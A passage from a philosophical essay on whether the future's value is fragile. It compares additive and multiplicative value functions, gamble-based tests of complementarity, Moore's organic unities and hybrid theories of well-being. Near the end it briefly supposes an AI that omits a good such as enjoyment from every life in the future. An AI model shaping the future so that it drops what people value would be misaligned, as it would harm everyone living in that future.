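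It follows that no set of such choices, however large, can show that value is fragile in the sense that a large percentage of it would be lost, as long as every attribute is present to some degree. Harvey (1987) makes the general point in *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs* that Debreu's sum does not represent degrees of preference. This is easy to miss because, once we choose to represent a ranking by a sum, the ranking determines that sum apart from its zero and unit. Complementarity has the same problem. Weinstein (2017) notes in *Complementarity Revisited* that the sign of the interaction between two goods depends on which function one picks to represent the same preferences.

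Taking logarithms doesn't turn the product into a sum when an attribute can be wholly absent, because zero has no logarithm. Under the product, all futures that lack at least one attribute tie, and a ranking would show those ties.

Adding up the wrong scores can also cause mistakes in practice. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. Asked which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person naturally answers 0.6. But the sum that matches this person's ranking of lives adds logarithms, and on that scale the halfway point is 0.447. The person would give up 40 of 50 years to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same 40 years to raise it from 0.447 to 1. An analyst who builds a sum from the answer of 0.6 may rank lives in an order the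 person would reject.

### The all-or-nothing test

Gambles can distinguish a sum from a product. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a future has novelty and experience, and the future has everything else. In the all-or-nothing gamble, the toss decides whether it has both or neither. In the other gamble, the toss decides which one of the two it has. Each attribute has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in whether the attributes occur together.

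If value is additive, the two gambles are equally good. This is an instance of *additive independence*, which holds when preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, not on how the attributes are combined. In the 1960s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that utility is a sum exactly when this condition holds. A person who prefers the all-or-nothing gamble treats the attributes as complements, and one who prefers the other gamble treats them as substitutes. The difference in expected utility between the gambles is half the interaction contrast.

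Bacchus and Grove use health and wealth as an example. Having both has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. A coin toss between both and neither has an average utility of 2.5. If separate coins decide health and wealth, the average is 2. A coin toss between health alone and wealth alone averages 1.5. So this person wants health and wealth to come together, even though the person always wants more of each.

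If novelty and experience are each worthless without the other, the all-or-nothing gamble is worth half as much as the best future, and the alternative is worth nothing. The shifted sum from earlier gives both gambles a value of 0. In the all-or-nothing gamble, the half chance of the best future is offset by the half chance of a future as bad as the best is good. The test therefore distinguishes the two rules, even though they agree about the loss of either one alone.

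It can also show how strong the complementarity is if we lower the chance of getting both attributes rather than neither until the person no longer prefers that gamble. This happens at 50% if value is additive and the attributes matter equally, at about 28% in the worked example where each attribute alone is worth 0.1, and at just under 5% if losing one attribute leaves only 5% of the value.

Keeney's equation also implies that the answer will be the same when the third attribute, contact with real things, is missing. In the worked example, a future with one attribute is then worth 0.10 and a future with two is worth 0.35, and 0.10 divided by 0.35 is again about 28%. A person who gives a different answer in that case does not have preferences of this form. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* recounts Keeney and Raiffa's result that, when a person's preferences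 do have this form, one question is enough to decide between a sum and a product.

### Risk or complementarity?

The main objection to the test is that choices between gambles also reflect how people feel about risk. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney 1976) compares a policy that is sure to kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all or none. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney expects most people to prefer the sure loss. The example has only one attribute, so complementarity cannot explain the preference.

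With two attributes, caution alone can create an apparent interaction. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, considers someone who will receive *x* dollars this year and *y* next year, and who values the pair at x + βy, where β discounts the later payment. This is plainly a sum. But if the person dislikes risk in a standard way, their utility is

−e^(−γ(x + βy)) = −e^(−γx) × e^(−γβy)

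where γ measures the dislike of risk. This is a product. The person would turn down the all-or-nothing gamble, so the payments would look like substitutes, although each dollar adds the same amount whatever the other payment is.

A taste for risk has the opposite effect. A risk-lover might value each of the three attributes at exactly a third, so that the total *s* is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and choose between gambles using the utility (16.4^s − 1)/15.4. The four totals then have utilities of 0, 0.10, 0.35 and 1, as in the worked example. Choices between gambles over which attributes are present could not distinguish this person, whose values are additive, from a risk-neutral person who regards the attributes as complements.

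Caution can also hide complements. If the goodness of a future is a product, but a person's utility is the logarithm of that goodness, their utility is a sum and they will be indifferent in the all-or-nothing test. If people generally dislike risk, as in the case of the fish, a preference for all-or-nothing is good evidence of complements, because they hold it despite their caution. Indifference is much weaker evidence that the goods add.

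People also depart from expected utility. They weight probabilities unevenly and mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, so Bleichrodt, Schmidt and Zank (2008) warn in *Additive Utility in Prospect Theory* that preferences may fail an independence test because people don't maximize expected utility, even if their utility is a sum. Choices can also depend on what people compare the options with. A researcher earning $50,000 with 20 hours a week for research might see a job with $60,000 and 15 hours as a single improvement, or as a gain in pay and a loss of time. Someone asked about a future without novelty might likewise see it as a gain on today's world or as the loss of something they already have.

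One could answer the objection by defining value to include a person's attitude to risk. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, the value of a future is the chance of the best future that one would accept in its place. That is the right quantity for deciding whether to gamble with extinction. But Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would mourn a future without boredom seems to be about how good that future is, and two people could agree on how good it is while accepting different bets.

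### Measuring strength of preference directly

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin offered a way to separate the two in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979). Their method asks people to compare improvements instead of gambles. Smith and Dyer give the example of a doctor who rates San Francisco at 100 as a place to work, Boston at 60, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. On a *measurable* value function, these ratings mean that moving from Boston to San Francisco, a gain of 40, is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, a gain of 15. Taking the square root of each rating would keep the cities in the same order, but the first gain would become about 2.3 and the second about 3.9, so the second move would now be the bigger improvement.

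For a measurable sum, three conditions are sufficient. The attributes must be preferentially independent. Judgments of improvement must agree with preferences, so that if *x* is better than *y*, going from any worse outcome to *x* is a bigger step than going from it to *y*. And for at least one attribute, the size of an improvement must not depend on the levels of the others, which is *difference independence*. A weaker version of this last condition requires only that the order of improvements stay the same, and together with preferential independence it allows a sum or a product. (*On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* later added a technical condition that the theorem needs.)

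In Yudkowsky's cases, difference independence fails if making a discovery genuine is a bigger improvement when somebody feels it than when nobody does. That failure would have nothing to do with risk. Difference independence also fails in Smith and Dyer's example of valuing lives, because better health is a bigger improvement in a longer life.

With both kinds of function, we can estimate the role of risk. Abbas describes how Dyer and Sarin compared the curvature of a person's utility, which comes from gambles, with that of their measurable value. They attributed the difference to the person's attitude to risk. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (1984) derives how the two functions can relate when each is a sum or a product. The risk-lover described above is one such combination, with additive value and multiplicative utility.

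Many economists distrust this approach because a judgment that one improvement is bigger than another does not correspond to any choice. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that, if someone asked him to make such a comparison, he would respond "by asking what it meant". Smith and Dyer debate this doubt with each other, with Smith as the sceptic. Smith suggests using money instead. If a doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, then being in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her, and analysts can add such amounts for each attribute. Dyer replies that they can do so only if the $20,000 does not depend on her salary or on the prestige of the post, which amounts to assuming difference independence. Smith accepts this. Dyer defends strength of preference mostly on practical grounds, because he has found that people are quite willing to compare improvements,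 even when no money is involved.

Whole futures have no price, but two distant worlds can replace the coin in the all-or-nothing test. In the first arrangement, one world has both novelty and experience and the other has neither. In the second, one world has only novelty and the other has only experience. Preferring the first arrangement suggests that the attributes are complements, and a dislike of risk can't affect the choice because neither arrangement involves chance. The inference assumes that the worlds contribute separately to the total, which may not hold for novelty, because whether something is new may depend on what other worlds contain. A dislike of inequality could also affect the choice, much as a dislike of risk could in the coin version. Harvey treats the two attitudes as close parallels, and a person who wants worlds to be equally good has a reason to choose the second arrangement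 even if the attributes are complements. But that reason is weak here, because the world with neither attribute has nobody in it to be worse off.

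## Organic unities: wholes worth more than their parts

Someone who would rather put novelty and experience in the same world than in separate ones treats them as complements, but may be wrong to do so. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether some goods are worth more together than apart, and most of the dispute goes back to the English philosopher G. E. Moore. He called a whole *organic* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

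### Moore's beautiful object

The idea comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore was writing about *intrinsic* value, which a thing has for its own sake and not because of its effects. His example is being conscious of a beautiful object. He thought this had great value, but that the object had comparatively little if nobody was aware of it. Most people would say it would then have none.

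Moore concluded that the value of seeing the beautiful thing must depend on the combination of consciousness and object, because consciousness does not add a large fixed value wherever it occurs. Consciousness is part of every state in which someone is aware of something, and some of those states have little value or are even bad. A bad object doesn't always explain this, since the object may be as neutral as a blank wall.

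Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the unseen object is worth 1, awareness of something dull is worth 2, awareness of the beautiful object is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. The interaction contrast is then 100 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 97.

Moore's general principle is that there is "no regular proportion" between how good a whole is and what its parts are worth when added together. He was certain that a good thing and an indifferent one can form a whole far better than the good thing alone, and that two bad things can form a whole much worse than their combined badness. He thought it at least possible that adding something bad could improve a good whole. The definition also covers wholes worth less than the sum of their parts, so it would include a washing machine with a laundrette downstairs as well as a balcony with sun.

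Moore also called each part a necessary condition for the good of the whole, and compared it with a means. Lighting is a means to seeing a painting. If the laws of nature let people see in the dark, the same good could exist without lamps. But the painting is part of the good, so the good could not exist without it under any laws of nature. Yet the painting by itself may have no more intrinsic value than the lamps. Someone who listed only things that are valuable on their own could therefore leave out the painting and lose a great deal of value.

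This is a weaker kind of necessity than the fragility argument requires. For Moore, a part is necessary for the value of the particular whole it belongs to. If a painting burns, a concert across the road is as good as before.

### Where the extra value goes

Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, which it can keep when its surroundings change. The extra 97 must then belong to the whole. Thomas Hurka calls this the *holistic* interpretation of organic unities and contrasts it with a *conditionality* interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard has defended. On that interpretation, the parts change in value when they come together, so the whole needs no value of its own.

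Let x₁ be the beauty of the object and x₂ the degree of awareness, each from 0 to 1. With the numbers above, the holistic interpretation gives

V = x₁ + 2x₂ + 97x₁x₂

and the conditionality interpretation might give

V = (1 + 97x₂)x₁ + 2x₂

These are the same function with a bracket in a different place. Both are cases of the form Keeney derived for two attributes. Hurka showed that the two interpretations can always give the same overall value, even though they differ on what intrinsic value is.

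We could equally group the interaction term with awareness, as (2 + 97x₁)x₂. Awareness could therefore account for anything from 2 to 99 of the 100, depending on how we divide that term. However we divide it, we would lose 99 without awareness and 98 without the object. Similarly, if novelty and experience interact, neither has a definite share of the future's value, so fragility has to be judged by how much value we would lose without each.

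The interpretations differ over the value of the parts, most visibly in cases of malicious pleasure. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, imagines that John takes pleasure in Mary's pain, and rates this state at −10. On Moore's view, John's being pleased could still be worth +5, with the whole contributing a further −15. On the conditionality view, the pleasure itself is bad in this setting.

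Dancy's *Are there organic unities?* (2003) argues from a link between values and reasons that even intrinsic value varies with context. Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) defends Moore's view that it stays fixed, partly because fixed values preserve that link better. The disagreement doesn't matter for the value of whole futures, because the totals can be the same on either view.

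### The additive fallacy

Organic unities cast doubt on a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether a factor matters, a philosopher describes two cases that differ only in that factor and asks whether one is worse. In a famous example by James Rachels, recounted by Brown, one man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and does nothing. Rachels judged that neither is worse, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

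The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls these *contrast arguments*. In *The additive fallacy* (1988), he objects that they rest on a hidden assumption that value is additive. If it isn't, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still make a difference in another.

For example, if every universe without experience is worthless, adding novelty to one doesn't make it any better, but novelty might still matter enormously to someone who could enjoy it.

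The fallacy can also exaggerate the value of an attribute. Yudkowsky's cases, too, contrast a good future with the same future missing one thing. Even if removing experience from the best future would destroy all its value, adding experience to a future with little else in it might not add that much. The mind that replays one perfect moment until the end of time has plenty of experience, but Yudkowsky thinks its future is worth almost nothing.

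### Contributing and enabling

Dancy also distinguishes features that contribute value, or give reasons, from features that merely allow others to do so. If I promise to help you move house on Saturday, my promise is a reason to turn up. It gives me that reason only if you didn't force me to make it, but the absence of force isn't a second reason to turn up. Dancy calls a condition like this an *enabler*.

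With three contributing attributes and one enabler, a simple rule for value would be

V = e × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

where e is 1 if the enabler is present and 0 if it is absent. Someone could hold that consciousness works this way and that discoveries and friendships do the contributing. Enablers differ from Moore's parts because they lie outside the good thing itself: the absence of a gun is no part of what is good about keeping a promise. The total does not reveal this difference. If value is x₁ × e, an observer who sees only how good each outcome is cannot tell whether e is a part of the valuable whole or a condition on it.

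Enablers are easy to overlook. In this formula, the enabler contributes nothing by itself, and the attributes inside the bracket add up as long as it is present. A list of everything that contributes value, even with accurate weights, would therefore omit the enabler, the only item whose loss would reduce the total to zero.

Context can also weaken a bad feature. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's remarks about inequality that arises only because extra people come into existence. Parfit says this inequality is a bad feature but does not make the outcome worse. These claims are hard to reconcile if every bad feature subtracts a fixed amount, and Dancy asks how to interpret them as consistent.

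### Can a better choice of parts restore the sum?

Some philosophers, often called atomists, think that apparent organic unities only show that we have divided the whole into the wrong parts. Their best case concerns virtue and happiness. On a view inspired by Kant, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates it with these values:

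| | Happy | Unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Virtue and happiness interact here, since the contrast is 6 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 4. But Graham Oddie proposed replacing happiness with desert, meaning whether people get what they deserve. If virtue scores 4 and desert scores 2, the happy virtuous person gets 6, the unhappy virtuous person 4, the unhappy vicious person 2 and the happy vicious person 0, which matches the original values exactly. This answer is substantive because people might well care about desert for its own sake, and because the numbers could have failed to fit.

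Oddie proved that no such redescription works if value requires both attributes and the other three outcomes are equally bad. Suppose a discovery is worth 1 if it is both felt and genuine, and 0 otherwise. Any two independent yes-or-no attributes would sort the four outcomes into a two-by-two table like the one above. If value is a sum, the table's two diagonals must have equal totals. But however we arrange the outcomes, the diagonal containing the felt and genuine discovery totals 1 and the other totals 0.

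The same reasoning covers less extreme cases. If the best outcome is worth 1 and each of the other three is worth at least 0 but less than half, the diagonal with the best outcome totals at least 1 and the other diagonal totals less than 1. So the method that works for virtue and happiness fails when losing either of two goods would remove most of the value and losing both would be no worse than having nothing.

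Brown thinks it arbitrary to require independent attributes. If there were exactly five outcomes to evaluate, no set of independent attributes could describe them, because five is a prime number. He requires only that the parts do not overlap, and proves that some sum then fits the outcomes' values, whatever they are. Applied to the discovery, his method adds a third of a point for each of three facts: that the discovery is not merely felt, that it is not merely genuine, and that it is not neither. It subtracts two thirds of a point if the discovery is not both felt and genuine. The full discovery scores 1, and each of the other outcomes scores 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. The arithmetic is correct, but the method counts the interaction as one of the parts, because one item on the list is the absence of the combination.

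Zimmerman discusses several other ways to treat the value of a whole as a sum. One is to count hidden parts, such as the relation between the parts already listed. W. D. Ross, who accepted organic unities, would not allow this, because the presence of two elements together is not a third element. Zimmerman thinks this is less clear when the parts are states of affairs instead of objects.

Zimmerman himself proposes that some parts have no value at all, not even zero. "John is pleased" is too incomplete a description to evaluate, much as "a flat with a balcony" is too incomplete to price. If so, malicious pleasure is bad without having any good part. On this view, we should add up only *basic* values, which belong to states that have value although none of their parts do. Otherwise we would count the same evil repeatedly, once for John's pleasure at Mary's pain, again for his taking that pleasure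 while sitting, and again for his taking it while sitting and smoking a cigar.

On this approach, the smallest valuable item might be a discovery that is both genuine and felt, as in the earlier example. The future's value would then be a sum over all such discoveries, but the sum would lose every term if nobody felt anything.

In the case of compassion, Zimmerman grants that the sufferer's pain is bad and suggests that the appropriateness of the emotion could offset it. He admits that he has no argument that the values balance this way, but he knows of no good reason to deny it. He doubts that much depends on the dispute, because both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are. That seems right for fragility, since an omission destroys the same amount of value however we divide that value up.

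### Does adding the wholes together work?

The atomist can still make the substantive claim that once we have found the right items, their values add together. A case from Roderick Chisholm tests this claim. Suppose that looking at a certain painting is slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music. Now suppose that you will also look at an exact copy of the painting. Combining the copy with the music seems better than combining it with the original painting, because the music offers some variety.

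The painting is better than the music when each is alone, but worse when the copy is added to each. This would be impossible if the value of each whole were the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher Erik Carlson points out that additive measurement requires *monotonicity*, meaning that if one thing is better than another, it must remain better when the same third thing is added to each. He suggests that, at least on Moore's assumptions, organic unities are wholes that violate this condition.

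A defender of sums could adopt the conditionality interpretation and say that the music becomes more valuable alongside a painting. But one could instead say that the copy becomes less valuable next to the original. The painting would then still be better than the music, so the reversal would remain. Carlson sees no reason to prefer the first description except the wish to save monotonicity.

Carlson has also argued that Moore's principle by itself is compatible with additive measurement. The product of positive amounts helps show how. It satisfies monotonicity when we combine levels of different attributes, and a sum of logarithms gives the same ranking. Yet on the scale that gambles determine, the whole differs from the sum of its parts, so it is an organic unity by Moore's definition. A strictly necessary condition does violate monotonicity, because it creates ties.

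### How large the interaction is

Moore's definition requires only that the value of the whole differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If two parts are worth 50 each and the whole is worth 101, the whole is an organic unity, but losing either part still leaves about half the value. Chisholm's preference for variety could be equally mild. Moore did say that a whole can be "immensely greater" than the sum of its parts, as with the beautiful object, but most of the future's value might lie in things that have nothing to do with beautiful objects.

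To get from an organic unity to fragility, one needs a premise about how little each whole is worth without the missing part, and another about how much of the future's value lies in wholes that need it. Suppose that the values of these wholes add up and that none is negative. Let *s* be the share of the future's value in wholes that need a certain attribute, and *r* the fraction of that value that survives without it. If nothing else takes their place, the value left is

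1 − s(1 − r)

In the example with awareness and beauty, the whole keeps 1% of its value without awareness (r = 0.01). If 60% of the future's value were in wholes like that (s = 0.6), losing awareness would still leave about 41% of the total. A 99% loss would require s to be at least 0.99, even if the affected wholes kept none of their value.

Yudkowsky's argument requires that losing any one of several attributes would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so most of that value must lie in wholes that need all of them. For example, if losing novelty, losing contact with real things and losing experience would each remove 99% of the value, then at least 97% of it must lie in wholes that need all three.

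## Lists of goods and whether one missing good spoils the rest

Philosophers have asked what remains when one good is missing mostly in debates about *well-being*, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. On an *objective-list theory*, several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants them. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives as examples knowledge, moral goodness, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The rival theories are hedonism, on which the best life is the happiest one, and desire theories, on which the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Parfit borrows an example from John Rawls about a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he knows he could do great and useful work in mathematics. If only his desires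 matter, counting grass may be better for him, but a list theorist can deny that it is.

### What a bare list leaves open

Two people could agree on every item on the list and still disagree about a life without knowledge, because one adds the items up and the other multiplies them. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, similarly says that even if we knew how much pleasure and how much of all the other goods a life contained, it would still be "a substantive question" how they contribute to its overall score.

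People often read a plain list as a sum:

W = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here W is well-being, gᵢ is the amount of good *i* in the life, and wᵢ is its weight. A life that lacks one good loses only that term, and enough of the other goods can make up for it. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, sees a problem with this. Many people reject hedonism because it implies that a life of intense but mindless pleasures, such as rolling in the mud, could be ideal. Adding knowledge to the list makes that life fall short, but if the goods simply add up, more intense pleasures would make up for the missing knowledge.

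Parfit objects to another kind of adding, which sums the good in a life day by day. Suppose you could have either fifty wonderful years or an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up whatever is good for you, the drab life eventually has the larger total, but Parfit does not believe that it would be better. The example doesn't support the product, because someone who multiplied the goods within each day and then added up the days would get the same result.

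The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum refuses to let one good pay for another, for reasons of justice. Her list has ten *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be something, and it includes bodily health, affiliation with others and play. She argues that a just society owes every citizen a threshold level of each, and cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. A society meets this standard only if

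g₁ ≥ t₁, g₂ ≥ t₂, …, g₁₀ ≥ t₁₀

where tᵢ is the threshold for capability *i*. This resembles the gate from earlier, but a society that misses one threshold does not score zero. If it left its citizens no time to play, it would fail the standard, but their health would still matter and losing that too would be worse. So one can refuse to trade goods against each other without thinking that one missing good spoils the rest.

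### Parfit's composite view

At the end of the appendix, Parfit describes a view on which a missing good spoils the rest, though he says only that someone might hold it. He starts from a common argument for hedonism. Hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good if the person neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment.

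Parfit replies that this assumes a whole is worth the sum of its parts. If knowledge and enjoyment are each worth nothing without the other, taking away the knowledge also removes all the value, so a list theorist could use the same reasoning to attribute all the value to the knowledge. On the composite view, both sides treated as sufficient "something that was only necessary".

For a single good, the strict version of this view is W = e × g, where e is how much the person enjoys or wants the good. For several goods, the natural extension is

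W = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ

Each good has its own e because, as Hurka points out, the pleasure has to be *in* that good. Someone who eats chocolate while reading a poem that bores them has both pleasure and poetry but isn't enjoying the poetry.

Under this formula, a life scores 0 if it has no enjoyment or nothing worth enjoying. But a life without knowledge loses only one term, and a person who enjoys friendship and beauty keeps the value of both. A life therefore needs both enjoyment and something worth enjoying to have value, but it doesn't need every good on the list. The formula fits two of Yudkowsky's cases, the false discovery and the unfelt one. It fits the case of endless repetition only if repeating an activity makes it less worth enjoying.

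### Hybrids that are less strict

Parfit writes that enjoyment and objective goods might each have "little or no value" without the other, and the difference between little and none matters here. Hurka calls theories that combine the two *hybrids*. A *radical* hybrid gives neither half any value alone, while a *moderate* one gives each half some value alone and the combination extra value. An *asymmetrical* hybrid gives only one half value on its own.

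Hurka considers the philosopher Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life moderate. Wolf holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so neither being bored by worthy work nor being thrilled by something worthless is meaningful. But meaning is only one element of a good life, and attraction and attractiveness each have some value without the other.

Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, makes well-being depend on how much pleasure you take in a good, how valuable it is, and how fully you possess it. As Hurka describes this theory, goods you don't enjoy add nothing to your well-being, and enjoying things that aren't good adds a little at best. But Kagan distinguishes how well off you are from how good your life is, so knowledge you don't enjoy can still improve your life.

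The table uses made-up weights that give a life with full enjoyment of a fully worthwhile good a score of 1.

| View | Well-being | No enjoyment | Nothing worth enjoying | Interaction contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list | 0.5e + 0.5g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moderate hybrid | 0.2e + 0.2g + 0.6eg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetrical, enjoyment has value alone | 0.2e + 0.8eg | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
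| Asymmetrical, the good has value alone | 0.2g + 0.8eg | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Radical hybrid | eg | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four hybrids treat enjoyment and worthwhile things as complements, but only under the radical one does losing either half leave nothing.

### Chocolate, Picasso and Aristotle

Extra physical pleasures, such as the pleasure of eating chocolate, surely make an already good life at least a little better. Hurka takes this objection to the radical view from the philosopher Brad Hooker. Under W = e × g, this pleasure adds nothing unless eating chocolate is a worthwhile activity in its own right.

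Unenjoyed achievements raise a similar problem for the radical view. In an example Hurka takes from the philosopher Alexander Sarch, a genetic fluke leaves a man unable to feel pleasure or pain, but he still achieves many remarkable goals. His life seems better than if he had joylessly watched paint dry. In Hurka's more realistic hypothetical case, Picasso paints only for money and would have counted blades of grass if it had paid better, but his life is otherwise full of love and pleasure. On the radical view, his life would have been just as good if he had earned the same money by counting grass, which Hurka finds hard to accept.

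A defender of hybrids can deal with the chocolate by adding pleasure of any kind to the list as a separate good:

W = cP + e₁g₁ + … + eₙgₙ

where P is the person's total pleasure and c is its weight. Hurka sees nothing wrong with this, since a hybrid theory need not be the whole truth about value. But if c is above zero, a life of nothing but pleasure is worth something, and how much depends on how large P can get.

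Hurka also suspects that a plain sum may be enough. He supposes that Aristotle took pleasure in what he falsely believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. That pleasure seems significantly good to Hurka because it was a fitting attitude to knowledge, even though Aristotle lacked the knowledge. If the pleasure and the knowledge each have substantial value alone, a life that lacks one may be worse only because it lacks that value. Hurka asks how we could tell whether the combination adds anything further. He claims only to have weakened the case for hybrids, not to have refuted them.

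In these examples, though, most of the person's life stays intact. Picasso has love and plenty of other pleasures, and Aristotle knew a great deal that was true. A value function can be nearly additive for lives like these and still collapse when a good disappears altogether, as the gate does below its threshold. Only the man who feels nothing has lost a good completely, and the judgement about him is only that his life is better than watching paint dry.

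### Sarch's search for a formula

Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, looks for a formula under which a life that lacks one of two goods can be worth something but never a great deal. The two goods are happiness, *h*, and success in worthwhile projects, *a*.

Sarch imagines Bill, who wants nothing and achieves nothing, but has a birth defect that makes him enjoy the tingle in his feet when he walks and the sound of his toilet flushing. Bill's life seems to be worth something, but it would be worth nothing if a life's value were the product of goods that include achievement or getting what one wants.

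A sum has the opposite fault. Jerry gets an enormous amount of happiness, X, from reading a worthless magazine, and achieves nothing. Kerry has X/4 of happiness and X/4 of success. Under a sum, Jerry's life is worth X and Kerry's only X/2, but Sarch thinks that Kerry's success might well make up for the difference.

Sarch first tries setting thresholds for happiness and success. If both reach their thresholds, well-being is roughly the sum of the two. If either falls short, well-being stays below the level of a "minimally good life", however much there is of the other. Suppose both thresholds are 10 and a minimally good life is worth 20. Someone with 1,000 units of happiness and 9.9 of success then has a well-being below 20, but with 10 units of success they would have a well-being of 1,010.

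Sarch admits that this jump is odd, and Pummer calls the general problem *hypersensitivity*. Suppose that a certain amount of pain puts a ceiling on how good a life without pleasure can be, but slightly less pain does not. If two such lives just on either side of that line gain the same huge amounts of knowledge and friendship, one can become better than the other by any margin, even though they differ only slightly in pain. Calling the line vague may not help, because on some theories of vagueness there is still a sharp line, even if nobody can know where it is. Pummer presents the problem as a point in favour of hedonism.

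The product is also hypersensitive if one of the goods has no upper limit. Knowledge has no value without enjoyment, but adding a trace of enjoyment can make the product arbitrarily high if there is enough knowledge. This can't happen if every good runs from 0 to 1, because raising enjoyment from 0 to 0.001 then adds at most 0.001 to the product. The gate still jumps on that scale, but by a limited amount.

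To avoid the jump, Sarch lets each good change how much the other counts. For positive amounts, the formula is

W = h^f(a) + a^g(h)

The exponent f(a) is 1 when success is at its threshold. It falls towards 0 as success decreases and rises towards 2 as success increases, and g(h) depends on happiness in the same way. So 100 units of happiness count as 100 for someone whose success is at the threshold, as 10 if low success lowers the exponent to 0.5, and as 1,000 if high success raises it to 1.5. Sarch (2012) also favours this theory in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*.

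Under this formula, a person with no success at all could still have an arbitrarily good life, because any positive power of *h* grows without limit. This conflicts with Sarch's claim that an extremely good life requires a lot of both goods under the formula. Making up for a missing good is possible, but it takes a very large amount of the other. At an exponent of 0.5, for example, 100 million units of happiness count as 10,000.

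### Well-rounded lives

Another option is what Hurka calls a *balancing* view, on which the less you have of one good compared with another, the more an extra unit of it is worth relative to the other. Someone with plenty of pleasure and little knowledge would gain more from a little knowledge than from a lot more pleasure. Hurka used economists' indifference curves to explain the value of balance in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987). He concluded that a balance of goods is better, other things equal, but that the best life for most of us involves moderate specialisation, because trying to do everything has drawbacks.

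Preferring balance does not settle whether a missing good spoils the rest. With *k* for knowledge and *a* for achievement, both of these formulas favour balance:

W = √k + √a

W = √(k × a)

If both goods start at 1 and one disappears, half the value remains under the first formula and none under the second. Hurka grants that, on a balancing view, a life with an immense amount of pleasure and no objective goods could in theory be ideal. That is possible under a formula like the first but not under one like the second.

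Knowing that moderate specialisation is best doesn't help us choose between the formulas either, because both can rank it first. Suppose that dividing your time evenly gets you to 0.4 in both goods, favouring one gets you to 0.7 in that good and 0.25 in the other, and giving everything to one gets you to 1 and 0. The first formula scores these lives at 1.26, 1.34 and 1, and the second scores them at 0.40, 0.42 and 0.

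### From one life to a whole future

Different lives within a future can supply different goods. If we score each of two lives as (enjoyment, worthwhile activity), we can multiply the scores within each life and then average the products, or average each score across the lives and then multiply the averages.

| Two lives | Average of all goods | Multiply within lives | Multiply the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
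| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the averages makes some sense for goods like mathematics and parenthood. A childless mathematician and a devoted father who can't do algebra can both have excellent lives, and a society with both kinds of people lacks neither good. Multiplying the averages makes less sense for enjoyment, because if one person makes discoveries but feels nothing, someone else's pleasure in chocolate doesn't make up for that lack of feeling.

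Someone else's pleasure in the *discoveries* might help, though. Hurka notes that Kagan is open to the idea that your well-being can consist partly in enjoying other people's knowledge. If so, the discovery and the enjoyment need not belong to the same life. Hurka doubts that such combinations across lives add anything extra. He thinks that if you are pleased by another person's happiness, the total is just her happiness plus your pleasure.

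Some lives can make up for a good missing from others only if they have that good themselves. In the fragility argument, an AI leaves a good out of every life. If all the lives are alike and their values add up, the future loses the same fraction of its value as each life does. With the made-up weights from earlier, a future in which nobody enjoyed anything would keep half its value under the plain list, a fifth under the moderate hybrid and none under the radical hybrid.

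We may underestimate such a loss if we judge it by single lives. A person who never discovers anything still takes medicines and reads books that depend on other people's discoveries. If nobody ever discovered anything, those medicines and books would be missing too.

Some goods may also belong to a future without belonging to any life in it. A future could consist of a billion exact copies of one excellent life, full of knowledge, love and beauty that the person enjoys. Each life contains every good on the list, so their total well-being is as high as it can be for a billion lives. But the future has only as much variety as one life, and we cannot use a theory of what is good for each person to decide whether that makes the future worse.

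## How the loss of novelty, of real objects and of consciousness each works

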